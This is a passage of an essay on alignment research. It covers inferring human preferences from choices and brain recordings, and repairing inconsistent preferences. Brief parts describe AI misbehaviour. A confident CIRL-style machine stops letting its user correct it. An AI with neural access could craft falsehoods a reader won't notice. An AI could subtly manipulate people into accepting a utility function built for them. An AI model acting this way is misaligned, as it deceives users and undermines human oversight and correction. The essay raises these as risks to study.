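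The model also fits poorly when people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need an exact estimate of how good every option is. The paper studies people who only need to learn well enough that their average performance approaches the best possible. An observer can work out which action such a person prefers in each situation, but can't draw general conclusions about how they rank the others.

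So it would help to learn a person's reward and their irrationality together, from the same data.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and the paper shows that this behaviour cannot determine both R and p.

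They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward is compatible with the behaviour π, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output π.

Such a planner looks like a cheat, and scientists normally exclude cheats by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this doesn't exclude them. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

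- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational about it.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and is perfectly irrational about it.

Each of these absurd explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number can shift what people will pay for something, and the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture.

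A second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Take any explanation that fits, reverse the reward, and reverse the planner's response to it. The new explanation fits equally well and is only slightly longer, because it needs just a couple of extra minus signs. This is the choice between β = 1 and β = −1 again, extended to everything the person does. (Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could contrive one in which the sensible explanation happened to be the shortest.)

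People often judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. If a man loses at chess and swears, people watching conclude that he was trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

Despite their result, researchers can often infer preferences by assuming that β is positive, which is itself a normative assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. We can fairly safely assume that drivers dislike traffic jams. It is much less obvious what the reader of a blunt reply to a poem wants, and people propose brain recordings for this sort of case.

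### What access to the brain adds

The theorem is about behaviour, so looking inside the head might seem to get around it. In 2020, Armstrong considered this possibility and distinguished three kinds of access to an agent. *Black-box* access reveals what the agent does in every situation. *White-box* access also reveals the agent's algorithm, including its parts and how they connect, but the parts are unlabelled. *Structured white-box* access adds labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

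Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing between them. But many sets of labels can also fit the same algorithm, and simplicity is again a poor guide for choosing between those. For example, one very simple labelling calls nearly the whole brain an action selector and labels only a wire leading into it as "preferences".

A brain recording provides partial and noisy white-box access. To see what is missing, suppose a device records a signal from the man who picks A 70% of the time, and that the signal depends on his preference:

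signal = k·Δu + noise

Suppose it averages 1.7. The observer now knows that β·Δu = 0.85 and k·Δu = 1.7, but reversing the signs of β, k and Δu together changes neither product. The data therefore fits a man who prefers A, tends to choose the option he prefers and has a signal that rises with what he likes, but it fits equally well a man who prefers B, tends to choose the option he likes less and has a signal that rises with what he dislikes. Another year of recordings would not show which description is correct.

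Grounding the signal in a known preference could settle the signs of k, Δu and β. The experimenters might offer the man fresh water and salt water when he is thirsty, and find that the signal is higher for the fresh water. If they assume that a thirsty man prefers fresh water, k must be positive. Δu and β must then be positive too, and a positive Δu means he prefers A.

This reasoning assumes that a thirsty man prefers fresh water, which almost anyone would accept. It also assumes that the signal means the same thing when he compares two chatbot replies. That is less certain, and to check it, the experimenters need other cases in which they already know what he prefers.

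They also can't define the signal by the choices they are trying to explain. If they fit a decoder to predict what he picks and call its output "value", the output will favour A because he usually picks A, even if he does so out of habit. This method still assumes that he chooses what he prefers, despite using brain data.

With independent grounding, a recording can show things that choices can't. The man in the fourth row of the table prefers B but clicks on A because he tends to click on the left. His signal would still be higher for B, which would distinguish him from a man who prefers A. Swapping the positions of A and B would be an easier way to find this out, but experimenters can't always rearrange a choice, and they may not know which habit to test for.

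Armstrong suggests assumptions that would narrow down the labels, such as that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and that a red face and shouting usually mean anger. People have to supply such assumptions, because no amount of unlabelled data contains them. This counts against the idea in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* of finding "value spaces" in unlabelled recordings. The method might well find patterns, but someone would still have to decide which were values.

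It is an open question how many labels this would take. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few would be enough for an algorithm to sort out the rest. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them.

A commenter on Armstrong's post was more hopeful and gave the example of hockey. When the teams switch ends for the second period, their play reverses direction, which is much easier to describe if you know which goal each team wants to score in. An AI system built to predict people's behaviour might therefore begin to model something like preferences by itself. Armstrong replied that the division most useful for prediction probably won't be the one that separates preferences from everything else, though he agreed that researchers should investigate this empirically. Another commenter wondered whether preferences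 are in the brain at all, or whether observers only infer them. In the second case, even a perfect brain recording with every part correctly labelled would have no part labelled "preferences".

### Working backwards from prediction errors

The survey by Mineault and colleagues describes a more specific way to use the brain's signals. In reinforcement learning, a *prediction error* is the difference between how well things turned out and how well the learner expected them to. It is usually written

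δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s) and V(s′) are how good the person's prospects were before and after the event, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The firing of many dopamine neurons roughly tracks δ. They fire in a burst at an unexpected reward, stop responding to it once the animal has learned to predict it, and fire below their normal rate when an expected reward does not arrive.

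If researchers could measure δ and both values, they could calculate the reward directly:

r = δ + V(s) − γ·V(s′)

Suppose an examiner tells a woman that she has passed an exam and also reads out her mistakes. Let the prediction error be δ = 0.5, the values of her states before and after be V(s) = 2 and V(s′) = 3, and the discount factor be γ = 0.9. Then the reward is r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′) = 0.5 + 2 − 2.7 = −0.2. Hearing her mistakes was slightly unpleasant, and the positive prediction error came from her improved prospects. But if a decoder misreads V(s′) as 2, the inferred reward is 0.5 + 2 − 1.8 = +0.7, which wrongly indicates that she enjoys hearing about her mistakes.

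The sign of a reward calculated for a single moment is also sensitive to errors in the other quantities. With everything else correct, assuming γ = 0.8 gives r = +0.1, and reading δ as 1.0 gives r = +0.3.

Decoding errors matter less for plans that extend over many moments. If the decoder always reads V(s′) as 2, the first reward is too high by 0.9. At the next step, s′ is the woman's current situation, so the same misreading makes the next reward too low by 1. Discounted by 0.9, this second error exactly cancels the first.

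This is an instance of a general result. Adding γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the situation, does not change which course of action is best, so behaviour alone cannot reveal whether such a term is present. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that an expert's behaviour identifies a reward only up to a term of this kind, even when the observer knows how the expert chooses.

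The prediction error is the reward plus a term of this form, with V in place of Φ, so maximising it leads to the same best behaviour as maximising the reward. A developer who wants to know what course of action suits someone might therefore need to measure only δ, not V. Multiplying δ by a positive constant would not change the best behaviour, but reversing its sign would.

The errors do not cancel if the decoder misreads a situation only some of the time, if γ is wrong, or if the person's expectations change as they learn. They also do not cancel if the aim is to find out how someone felt about a single sentence, as Long's approval proposal requires.

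*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a rare test of the connection between inferred rewards and recorded ones, using mice that moved spontaneously. Earlier researchers had given a simulated agent the mice's recorded dopamine as its reward, and the agent switched between movements as the mice did. This is roughly what the theory would predict if δ can stand in for r. The 2025 paper instead inferred rewards from the movements and compared them with the recorded dopamine. Allowing the reward distributions to be lopsided, as dopamine fluctuations are, significantly improved the match.

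The paper concludes that behaviour alone can reveal detailed features of the dopamine signal. That would support IRL, but it would also mean that brain recordings add less to what behaviour already shows. However, spontaneous movement in mice is very different from human values, and a match with dopamine doesn't prove that the method found what the mice wanted.

### Obstacles to finding the brain's reward function

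Mineault and colleagues also propose conditioning IRL on brain data, so that the inferred reward has to explain both the person's behaviour and the recording. They think this could reduce the ambiguity of IRL and its reliance on assumptions about rationality. The idea is still largely untested, because existing studies have generally inferred a reward from behaviour alone and then compared it with brain activity.

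Human rewards are difficult to infer because they are internal, combine many drives, including hunger, sleep, affection and social recognition, and depend on what the person has already had. Textbook reinforcement learning, by contrast, has one fixed reward that comes from outside, such as points in a game. In the example of the thirsty man, fresh water was a good way to ground the signal before he drank, but an hour later the same water might produce no response, or an unpleasant one. An experimenter who didn't know he had drunk could conclude that the decoder had failed. Rewards also change over a lifetime, so a decoder calibrated on a woman at 20 may not suit her at 50.

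Most of what people call values are learned, and little is known about how the brain builds them from basic drives. The best example Mineault and colleagues give comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a rendition goes better than expected and fire less when it goes worse. So the bird's brain is applying a standard it learned from another bird, which is at least a little like a person learning from a teacher what makes a good poem. Human studies have mostly used gambling and money tasks designed to isolate a single mechanism, which reveal little about such standards.

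Another obstacle they list is that IRL has worked only on small problems and under assumptions that probably don't hold. The Google Maps system weakens the objection about problem size, but it learned from 110 million trips, and no dataset of brain recordings has a comparable number of examples.

One alternative is to train artificial networks on different goals and see which network best predicts brain activity. That network's goal might be the one the brain is trained to achieve. In practice, this method has not distinguished goals well. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which two language models predicted listeners' brain responses to podcasts equally well, though one had learned to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English. Scores on nine benchmarks for predicting visual brain activity had also stayed roughly flat for six years. Neural imitation faces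 a similar problem, since a model can match brain activity well without having the brain's goals.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests instead studying the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially those behind social and moral feelings, and building edited versions into AI systems. He estimates that about 96% of the human brain learns its contents from scratch, which makes an adult's mind too complicated to decipher directly. His approach would avoid having to decode an adult's opinions, but it wouldn't reveal them. For example, knowing the drives that make people care about honesty is not enough to predict whether a particular woman wants an honest opinion of her poem.

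### From a value signal to a person's good

Even a perfect reading of someone's values from their brain may not reveal what is good for them. *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?* (Zhu, 2025), a theoretical paper about public policy, distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse: the neural recording, the quantities in a model of decision-making (such as V and δ), and the person's welfare, U. A recording can provide evidence about V, but someone has to decide what U is and defend that decision.

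He illustrates this with a model of self-control. The utility that drives a choice is a mixture of a long-run and a short-run utility:

utility acted on = λ·(long-run utility) + (1 − λ)·(short-run utility)

Suppose a cigarette has a long-run utility of −4 and a short-run utility of +2 for a smoker who is trying to quit. On a calm afternoon λ is 0.7, the total is −2.2, and he doesn't smoke. In a bar, the smell of smoke lowers λ to 0.2, the total rises to +0.8, and he smokes. An accurate decoder would read −2.2 in the afternoon and +0.8 in the bar. Calling his preference in the bar a mistake requires deciding that his long-run utility is the one that counts. Most people would agree with that judgment, and the smoker might too, but it doesn't come from the brain data.

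Zhu sets four conditions for using neural data in claims about welfare. The signal must track the intended quantity across tasks and people. Researchers must rule out, or at least acknowledge, rival models that fit the same data but have different implications for welfare. They must state and justify their standard of welfare. Finally, they must explain how the data would be used in practice and what that would mean for privacy and fairness.

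The second condition is hard to meet. Perhaps λ never changed, and the smoker gets more pleasure from a cigarette in a bar. This explanation could predict the same choices and brain activity as a model in which λ changes, but if it is correct, he may not be making a mistake.

These conditions apply to any attempt to use a brain signal as the reward for an AI system. Zhu warns that a system trained to maximise activity in the striatum, one of the brain's reward regions, might steer people towards things that are rewarding now but bad for them later. Ratings have a similar weakness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that optimising for people's stated preferences is not the same as analysing their welfare, unless there is a reason to interpret the learned reward as a measure of welfare.

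Zhu's four conditions don't specify a standard of welfare, so two teams could meet all of them and train systems that treat the smoker differently. Neural imitation can copy him without such a standard, but it would also copy his desire for a cigarette when he is in a bar.

### When more data makes a system behave worse

More evidence about what people want should make a value-learning system better, or at least no worse, but a commenter on Long's post doubted that this is true of current designs. His clearest example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. The machine lets the person correct it because the correction is informative, so it has less reason to do so if it can already predict the person accurately.

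In a simple example with invented numbers, a machine is considering a plan worth +10 to its user if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't, and it estimates a 60% chance that she will like it. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking first lets her veto a bad plan, but the delay subtracts 0.5. The machine asks because doing so is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 on average, which is more than going ahead.

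Suppose her brain recordings raise the machine's confidence to 99%. Going ahead is now worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.4, so it stops asking. If the 99% is justified, she loses very little. But if the decoder has the sign of her signal wrong, the machine is confidently mistaken and no longer gives her a chance to correct it. A badly grounded recording can therefore be worse than none. Extra data alone doesn't prevent this, but developers could keep the machine's uncertainty about the decoder in the calculation or require it to ask regardless.

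The commenter also worried that, to explain brain data, a system might model neurons and blood flow rather than wishes and reasons. Such a model could predict the recordings very well but be of little use for working out what anyone wants. He concluded that value learning needs designs with a principled argument for why more data would lead to better results. More recordings do make a neural imitation model better at predicting recordings, but there is no such argument that they make it behave better.

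### Knowing values and pursuing them

All of this concerns how a system might find out what people want. In a reply to *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, niplav objected that this is not the hard part, and that alignment is about "making cognition aimable at all". A con artist may understand what an elderly widow wants better than her children do without wanting it for her.

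*Neuroscience and Alignment*, an essay in favour of decoding human values from the brain, offers a partial answer. The human brain is a working example of a system with human values, and the essay's author thinks that artificial networks work for some of the same reasons that brains do. Researchers who learned how a brain comes to have its values might therefore learn how to give them to a machine. They would need to understand the mechanism that makes values guide action, which requires much more than a decoder. The author hopes that this mechanism can be separated from the rest of the brain, and is more pessimistic about alignment if it can't.

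One commenter thought locating the values would be most of the work, because someone must first decide what to look for. Another compared human moral reasoning to a puddle, which fits its hole because the hole shaped it, and suggested that the same reasoning might not fit a brain 357 times larger. The author replied that most people would be unlikely to lose the drive not to kill their friends and family, and that what determines a person's values is a technical question, though perhaps a hard one.

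Preference inference only partly answers niplav's objection. It produces an explicit statement of the preferences the system has inferred, which people can read and correct. If the system infers that a woman enjoys hearing about her exam mistakes, someone can notice this before the system acts on it. Developers can also use the inferred reward in training, but a system that scores well in training may still pursue something else when conditions change.

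Imitation comes closer to an answer because it doesn't require developers to give the model a separate goal. Training directly shapes what the model does, and if the model behaves as a decent person would, it may not matter much whether it "has" that person's values. But this applies only to the part of the model that copies behaviour. The part that predicts brain activity just provides knowledge of how people react, which a system could use for any purpose.

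For this reason niplav also thought it was a bad idea to give an unaligned AI system access to anyone's neural state. A system that can predict when a reader's brain will register an error could use the prediction to remove false statements from its replies, or to find false statements the reader won't notice.

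## Making inconsistent preferences consistent

Preferences inferred from choices or brain recordings may be circular. Suppose a man can spend Friday evening at work, in the pub or visiting his father in hospital. He picks work over the pub because he has a deadline, and the pub over the hospital because he dreads hospitals. But he picks the hospital over work because he thinks a son shouldn't put his job before his father. No ranking of the three options fits all three choices, so anyone who wants a ranking has to overrule at least one of them.

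### Errors that look like conflicts

Some cycles are only measurement errors. Suppose the man really ranks A over B over C, and each reading of a pair is right 75% of the time. A false cycle can appear in two ways. The readings of A against B and B against C may be right while the reading of A against C is wrong, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.14. Or the first two may be wrong and the third right, with a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.05. The total is about 0.19, so nearly one in five people with consistent preferences would seem to have circular ones.

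Taking the majority of nine independent readings per pair cuts this to about 0.05, which may still be too high if real cycles are rare. The table assumes that 20 people in 1,000 have a real cycle.

| Readings per pair | False cycles | Real cycles that show up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 9 |
| 9 | 46 | 17 |
| 25 | 3 | 20 |

Most of the apparent cycles are still false with nine readings per pair. With 25, most are real, but ranking 20 options would then take 4,750 readings, because there are 190 pairs. Methods that use all the comparisons together can work with fewer readings. niplav describes a 2022 experiment by Kirchner in which a neural network recovered the correct order even though 10% of the comparisons were noise.

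Repetition doesn't help with errors that recur. If a decoder mistakes strong emotion for approval, it will misread the hospital visit the same way every time. Repetition also doesn't help when a person doesn't care which option they get. Each reading is then random, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time however many readings the experimenters take. They should therefore look at the size of each majority. A 5 to 4 majority is much weaker evidence of a preference than 9 to 0.

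A cycle that persists when the choices are repeated, with a large majority for each preference, is evidence of either a real conflict or a change in context. Perhaps the man had a deadline when he chose between work and the pub, but had met it by the time he chose between work and the hospital. In that case, "work" stood for two different options, and he was never inconsistent. In notes on repairing preferences, niplav (2022) treats detecting real inconsistency as a separate problem, which the repair methods assume has already been solved.

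### Finding the nearest ranking

niplav found no academic work on the general question of how to make inconsistent preferences consistent, and proposed two methods in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. Both represent preferences as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an option, and an arrow from A to B means that the person prefers A to B. Arrows in both directions mean indifference, and no arrow means that the person can't compare the two. In a consistent graph, exactly one arrow joins each pair and no path of arrows leads back to its start.

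To keep as many of the person's comparisons as possible, the first method looks for the consistent graph that requires the fewest changes. Adding or deleting an arrow counts as one change, so reversing an arrow counts as two.

For the man's Friday evening, reversing any one of the three arrows breaks the cycle, so three rankings are equally near:

- work, pub, hospital
- pub, hospital, work
- hospital, work, pub

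Each option comes first once, so the method gives him no help in deciding where to go.

Such ties are common. One of niplav's examples has seven options and seven comparisons, five of which form a cycle. Of the 5,040 possible rankings, 49 tie for nearest to these preferences. niplav calls the number of tied rankings the "confusion" of the preferences. Average confusion rose with the number of options in the small graphs niplav could check, and niplav conjectures that it grows without limit.

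The method is also slow. Finding even one nearest ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Checking every ranking becomes impractical as the number of options grows, since 20 options have more than two quintillion rankings.

### Splitting strengths into a ranking and a circle

The other method uses the strength of each preference. It relies on HodgeRank, an algorithm that Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, which gives every option a score. HodgeRank chooses the scores so that the differences between them match the preference strengths with the least squared error. The circular part of the preferences is what remains after subtracting these differences from the strengths.

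Suppose the man prefers work to the pub with strength 3, the pub to the hospital with strength 3, and the hospital to work with strength 1. The scores s should then satisfy

s(A) − s(B) = 3
s(B) − s(C) = 3
s(C) − s(A) = 1

No scores can satisfy all three equations, because the left-hand sides always add up to 0 and the right-hand sides add up to 7. The least-squares solution divides the 7 evenly, treating 7/3 of each comparison as the circular part. This leaves differences of 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, which give scores of 2/3 for work, 0 for the pub and −2/3 for the hospital.

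Without strengths, three rankings were tied. With them, there is a single best ranking, and it overrules only the man's weakest preference. But this ranking is weakly supported, because it accounts for only 2.67 of the 19 points in the sum of squared strengths, or 14%. The circle accounts for the other 86%. niplav's notes suggest using the size of the circular part as a measure of confusion, which a developer couldn't recover from the scores alone.

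The result also depends heavily on how accurate the preference strengths are. In the next table, only the strength of his preference for the hospital over work changes.

| Hospital over work | Work | Pub | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

At 3 the method finds no ranking, and at 4 it reverses the original one. The ranking in the last row also contradicts two of his three comparisons, although reversing one would have been enough to break the cycle.

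Brain recordings might help by showing how strong each preference is. Choices alone show only which option a person prefers, unless an observer assumes a model of how noisy choices are. Economists can also estimate strength from choices between gambles, but the standard theory for doing this assumes that preferences are already consistent. Assigning numbers to the strength of preferences has been controversial. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts how economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued a century ago that only people's choices give utility judgements a secure foundation.

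If some brain signal does rise with the strength of a preference, its readings must also be comparable across options. Suppose thinking about his father stirs the man so much that the decoder reads his preference for the hospital over work as 4 when it is really 1. The decoder gets the direction of every preference right, but the ranking comes out backwards because this one strength is inflated relative to the others. Multiplying all three strengths by four would not have changed the ranking.

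### What a repair has to give up

niplav compared the two methods on several criteria and found no clear winner.

| Criterion | Fewest changes | Hodge decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves consistent preferences unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Quick to compute | No | Yes |
| Gives a single answer | No | Yes, if it may contain ties |
| Keeps a clearly better group on top | Yes | Conjectured |
| Keeps every consistent part in at least one answer | No | No |

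The fourth criterion concerns preferences between groups of options. The man's preferences among work, the pub and the hospital may form a cycle, but if he prefers all three to an evening at the dentist, a repair should still rank the dentist last. niplav proved that the first method does this. For the second method, a computer search found no exceptions among all graphs with up to five options, or among random samples of graphs with up to 13.

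The last criterion is whether a method preserves the parts of a person's preferences that were already consistent. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among cheeses, but not among foods in general. It would be odd if a repair changed how they ranked the fruits, yet both methods sometimes make changes like this. In random graphs with seven options, the first method kept every consistent part intact 69% of the time and Hodge decomposition did so 64% of the time. Hodge decomposition's figure fell to 33% with ten options. Real preferences are probably much more orderly than random graphs, so these figures may exaggerate the problem.

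No method can satisfy this criterion and always give a short list of rankings. niplav proves this by stacking many three-option cycles, so that the person prefers every option in one cycle to every option in the next. Taking one comparison from each of n cycles gives a consistent part, and there are 3ⁿ ways to do this. A single ranking can keep only two of the three comparisons in each cycle, so it covers at most 2ⁿ of those parts, and covering them all takes at least (3/2)ⁿ rankings. For 20 cycles, or 60 options, that is more than 3,300. A system that returns one ranking therefore has to discard something the person was consistent about, and people have to decide what it may discard.

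### Preferences between gambles

So far the man has known what he would get, but most decisions have uncertain outcomes. For those, niplav finds neither of the representations tried satisfactory.

The best-known difficulty is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But the two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Without it, both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences between gambles can be summarised by a utility function when they satisfy a standard set of axioms, and under those axioms a person must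 choose the same way both times.

A graph with a strength on each arrow can't represent this pattern, because it records how much someone prefers $5 million to $1 million but not that the preference depends on whether the alternative is certain. A list of preferences between all possible gambles could, but it would be infinite, and niplav found no way to repair one. The methods therefore work best for choices between known outcomes, while an AI system acting for someone usually has to deal with uncertain ones.

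### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

niplav's graphs record what a person prefers but not why. Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann that behaviour can't determine preferences, set out a research agenda in 2019 that starts from the reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the page for a podcast about it, describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI system does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the right assumptions and the method of synthesis.

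Armstrong's basic unit is the *partial preference*, a comparison that someone makes in their own mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor." Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong defines preferences by what happens inside the head, and acknowledges that this definition is a normative assumption.

The synthesis has four main steps.

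1. Collect partial preferences, mostly by asking about simple hypothetical situations. The questions must be short, because a long one can create the preference it was meant to reveal.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each one to situations the person has not considered.
3. Put the weights on a common scale.
4. Add everything up to get a utility function.

*Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, then change the weights. For example, a person's wish to be more generous gives generosity more weight. People may also have views about the synthesis itself, as when a philosopher wants it to favour simple principles.

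The man's Friday evening shows how this synthesis differs from Hodge decomposition. Each of his choices drew on a different reason, but the synthesis applies every reason to every option. If the deadline adds 3 to work, duty adds 1 to the hospital and dread subtracts 3 from the hospital, then work scores 3, the pub 0 and the hospital −2. The cycle disappears because each option now has a single total, and totals can always be ranked.

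Now suppose he doesn't want his dread of hospitals to control his choices, and wants to be a better son. If these meta-preferences reduce the weight of dread to zero and multiply the weight of duty by four, work scores 3, the pub 0 and the hospital 4. He visits his father, and still prefers work to the pub. Hodge decomposition also put the hospital first when its strength rose to 4, but it moved the pub above work, which his reasons don't support.

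The outcome depends on the factor of four, which is invented. With any factor below three, he would stay at work. Armstrong's method therefore requires measuring the strength of meta-preferences as well as ordinary preferences, and meta-preferences may be harder to detect in a brain recording than a reaction to a plate of food.

Partial preferences would be difficult to find in the brain. Armstrong suggests that some future "super-version of fMRI" might reveal the symbols in a person's mental model directly. A decoder that outputs "approves" reveals far less, because it doesn't show what the person is comparing or which difference matters to them. Until such a scanner exists, the method would rely mainly on what people say and on psychology.

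Extending partial preferences is hard too. For example, many people want there to be more happy experiences in the world, but nobody knows how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Better machine learning may not solve this, because it is a philosophical problem. Armstrong proposes giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where familiar concepts become hard to apply. He estimated at least a 10% chance that his agenda would lead to safe AI, and was much more confident that some of its ideas would be useful elsewhere.

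### Repairs that the person would reject

With the original strengths, Hodge decomposition ranked the hospital last by overruling the man's weakest preference. But that preference, his feeling that a son shouldn't put work before his father, may be the only one of the three that he would defend. The method favors stronger preferences, while he may think that his strongest reaction, the dread, should count least. Counting changes to a graph doesn't solve this, because it treats every comparison as equally important. What counts as a small change is also debatable. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav asks whether adding information to someone's preferences is a larger change than removing it, and leaves the question open.

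Meta-preferences are meant to deal with this, but people may not be reliable judges of them. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that implementing what people say about how to reason over their preferences would often be disastrous. A man might sincerely say he wants all his values to follow from one simple principle, then be horrified by the results. The essay also argues that the agenda has too many hand-designed parts, when large models with few such parts have been more successful in fields like image recognition.

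A person might also reject the result because a machine produced it. Armstrong expects that people told "this is what you really prefer" would almost inevitably answer "no". He suggests involving them in constructing the utility function, and adds that the AI system might subtly manipulate them towards accepting the function if it were known to be fairly safe. After such manipulation, a person's agreement would no longer be evidence that the synthesis was right.

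Making preferences consistent also does not make them good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes consistency among a person's attitudes as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside whether the person's values are appropriate. Armstrong accepts that although his method would correct preferences based on false beliefs, a faithful synthesis of a cruel person's preferences would be cruel.

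### Whether consistency is worth having

The usual argument for consistency is that other people can exploit someone who lacks it. The man with the circular preferences has booked a hospital visit. He prefers the pub, so he will pay £5 to go there instead. He will then pay £5 to swap the pub for work, and another £5 to swap work for the hospital. He ends up with the hospital visit he started with and is £15 poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

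In practice he would probably notice by the second round, so the argument applies more to machines acting for people than to people themselves. Armstrong instead wants a utility function because it seems more likely than other kinds of goal to stay the same when an AI system modifies itself. niplav (2023) is less committed, and says in a short summary of the project that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms were chosen for convenience and not as an ideal of rationality.

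Armstrong also points out that much apparent inconsistency is harmless. A woman who wants lunch at noon but not at two has not contradicted herself. Her favourite film may depend on her mood, and she may want to keep having different moods. A system that averaged these preferences would give her a small lunch at both times and recommend a film she only somewhat likes.

The remedy is to describe the options more finely, as "lunch when hungry" and "lunch when full". But fine enough descriptions can remove any inconsistency. niplav notes that if the options are entire histories of the universe, every behaviour is compatible with maximising some utility function. So developers can't use consistency to identify which of a person's changes of mind are mistakes. Armstrong describes three ways to treat a fluctuating desire, such as wanting company on some days and not on others. It may be an error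 to correct, a real preference for variety, or a means to something deeper, such as feeling connected to people. Overusing the first or third reduces a rich set of values to a few simple ones, while overusing the second treats every passing mood as worth preserving. Armstrong thinks the choice among the three treatments should depend on the person's meta-preferences.

Missing preferences can also be worth leaving alone. A mother may refuse to say which of her two children she would save from a fire. In niplav's graph this is a missing arrow, which neither repair method can simply leave missing. The first method adds an arrow, inventing a preference for one child over the other. Hodge decomposition might give the children equal scores, but a small difference in how she compares each of them with something else could make one score higher.

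Developers could instead keep all the rankings that fit about equally well and have the system act on its own only where they agree, which is less drastic than forcing a single ranking or doing nothing. For the man's Friday evening, the three nearest rankings don't all agree on the order of any pair of options, so the system would ask him.

Repairing preferences early also has a drawback, because people's ideas about what the options are can change. Someone who likes "fish" may learn that dolphins are mammals and have to work out how they feel about fish and dolphins separately. niplav shows that with HodgeRank, repairing preferences after each change can give a different result from repairing them once at the end. In niplav's example, one order leaves a slight preference between two options and the other leaves none.

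### What an imitator does with a conflict

A model trained by neural imitation can reproduce the man's conflicting choices without anyone deciding which to overrule, just as it could for the woman who liked blunt replies in the morning and warm ones at night. All the evidence for resolving the conflict later remains available, including any trace his dread leaves in the recording.

An imitator doesn't even have to distinguish noise from conflict. Suppose a man prefers A to B to C, but his choice in each pair matches that order only 75% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies and draws a fresh choice for each pair will produce a cycle about 19% of the time, as often as his own choices do. Its developers could prevent this by having the model always pick the more frequent choice. But for the man whose cycle is real, that change would make the model produce the cycle every time.

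An assistant that copied him would also be vulnerable to the money pump. If it managed his diary and each change of booking cost £5, it could keep moving him from hospital to pub to work and back. He would stop when he saw the bill, but an imitator trained only on separate choices may have no example of him stopping. His choices between pairs also don't determine what the assistant should do when all three options are available.

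In the discussion beneath the critique of Armstrong's agenda, one participant argued that copying people's behaviour, even their answers to moral questions, isn't enough to deal with future possibilities, because people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar situations. Another thought that a system could find cases where plausible interpretations of someone's values conflict and ask about them. That would work for the man's Friday evening, where one more question might settle whether duty or dread should count, but less well for questions on which he would contradict himself no matter how often the system asked.

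## What brain recordings show about value

Inferring preferences from the brain requires a *value signal*, meaning activity that rises and falls with how much a person values an option. Most human studies have looked for one with fMRI, and two regions appear repeatedly in their results. The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC) is on the underside of the frontal lobe, near the midline. The *ventral striatum* is deeper in the brain and includes the nucleus accumbens. Some papers refer instead to the medial prefrontal or orbitofrontal cortex, which overlap with the vmPFC or lie next to it.

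### A signal shared by food, faces and money

Activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex correlates with every standard economic measure of value, whether people are considering snacks, lotteries, charitable donations or political preferences. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) summarises the meta-analyses that support this, from a literature that now exceeds 200 datasets. The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* adds pleasant smells, attractive faces and natural scenery to the list. In one experiment it describes, people traded money against attractive faces, and activity in the back part of the vmPFC tracked the rate at which they exchanged one for the other.

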